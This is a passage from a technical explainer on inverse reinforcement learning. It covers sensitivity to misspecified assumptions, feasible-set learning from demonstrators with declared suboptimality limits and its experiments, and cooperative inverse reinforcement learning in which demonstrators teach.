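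This failure requires rewards of around 200, so a learner biased toward small rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct assumptions would usually give nearly correct results, but left the analysis for later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how the size of an error in the assumptions affects the results.

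### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

A learner may not need a model of how demonstrators err if it knows roughly how much reward their errors lose. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), someone declares an upper limit εₖ on the suboptimality of each demonstrator k. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

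Write dₖ(s,a) for the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's average reward is then r·dₖ, and the constraint is

max r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

where the maximum is over the shares d that any policy can produce. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, which fixes the scale of the limits. As in Pauwels and colleagues' convex test, the learner looks for a reward r and a function v together, with

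v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator

where s₀ is the starting state. Here v is an upper bound on what any policy can earn, and each demonstrator has to come close enough to it. The constraints are again linear.

Adding a demonstrator removes exactly those rewards under which that demonstrator would be further from optimal than its declared limit allows, and it never adds rewards to the set.

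Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. One good demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time and is declared to be at most 0.1 below optimal. Ten bad demonstrators always take the second action and are declared to be at most 1 below optimal. No policy can be more than 1 below optimal on this scale, so the bad demonstrators' data don't rule out any reward. The good demonstrator's data rule out every reward under which the second action is better by more than 0.11. A maximum entropy method that uses the same temperature for everyone infers that the second action is better by 1, the most the scale allows, because that action makes up 92% of the data.

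**When the method recovers the right rewards.** The goal is to recover the set of rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues measure success by how far that policy can fall short of the best policy under any reward the learner keeps. They prove two bounds, the first of which guarantees a small shortfall if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit.

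The second requires the demonstrators to catch every wrong reward, meaning one whose optimal policy falls short by more than δ, but none of them has to be nearly optimal. A demonstrator catches a wrong reward if two conditions hold for some reward in the target set. Under that target reward, the demonstrator's shortfall must be within δ of its declared limit. Switching from the target reward to the wrong one must also increase the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator, which pushes that lead past the limit. If the demonstrators catch every wrong reward, the recovered policy's shortfall is at most δ. Loose limits make this harder, because a demonstrator well inside its limit catches few wrong rewards.

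The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one series, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use a single, different portal. The table gives the mean shortfall over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
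|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is the more impressive result, because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. In another test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. With all five demonstrators, it scored a perfect answer higher than a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

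But the shortfall in the table evaluates the true optimal policy under the learned reward, while the optimality gap evaluates the learned policy under the true reward. The two can differ widely, as in the example with two actions. The set always contains the constant reward, so the learner needs a rule for choosing a more useful one. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks actions at random, the second action is better by 0.11 under the chosen reward. The shortfall is therefore only 0.11, but the learned policy always takes the second action, so its optimality gap is the whole reward of 1.

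Ranking methods learn from statements that one demonstration is better than another. Kim and colleagues report that such a method did worse than both others on the grid, but they give no figures. They also construct a case with one optimal, two mediocre and one bad demonstrator, in which a ranking method chooses the mediocre demonstrators' favourite action. This case is weaker evidence against ranking methods than it looks, because the method is given only the comparisons in which the other three beat the bad demonstrator, not those in which the optimal one beats the mediocre ones. With those two comparisons added, it chooses the right action. The feasible-set method also gets more information, since it is given which demonstrator is optimal.

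A limit that is too high is safe, though it may not exclude any rewards. If a limit is too low, it can exclude the true reward, which both bounds assume never happens. In the two-action example, suppose someone confuses the demonstrators and sets the limit to 0.1 for the bad ones and 1 for the good one. The first action can then be better by at most 0.1, which excludes the true reward, and the selection rule picks a reward that makes the second action better by 1.

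The learner gets no warning of this, because a constant reward satisfies any limits, so the set is never empty, however wrong the limits are. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data. That requires another way to measure performance, which a learner without access to the true reward may not have.

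### Demonstrators who teach

A demonstrator may also depart from the optimal policy on purpose, to make its preferences clearer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), motivated by value alignment. They describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both can therefore benefit if the person teaches the robot what the reward is.

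In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.48, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, bringing the total value to 47.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The person's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the total is more than 3 higher. Making one of each is the person's best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly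 0.5.

An ordinary inverse method assumes that the demonstrator acts as if alone, so it can infer the wrong reward function from a good teacher's demonstrations. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, a robot learning to navigate a grid did better after demonstrations designed to be informative than after ones that simply maximised reward.

This approach leaves the ambiguity between planner and reward in place, because it only replaces the assumption that people act optimally alone with the assumption that they teach optimally, which is probably harder for them. The robot also has to know which kind of demonstrator it is watching. If a person working alone makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot should infer that the two are worth exactly the same, but if a teacher makes them, it should infer only that the difference in value is small.
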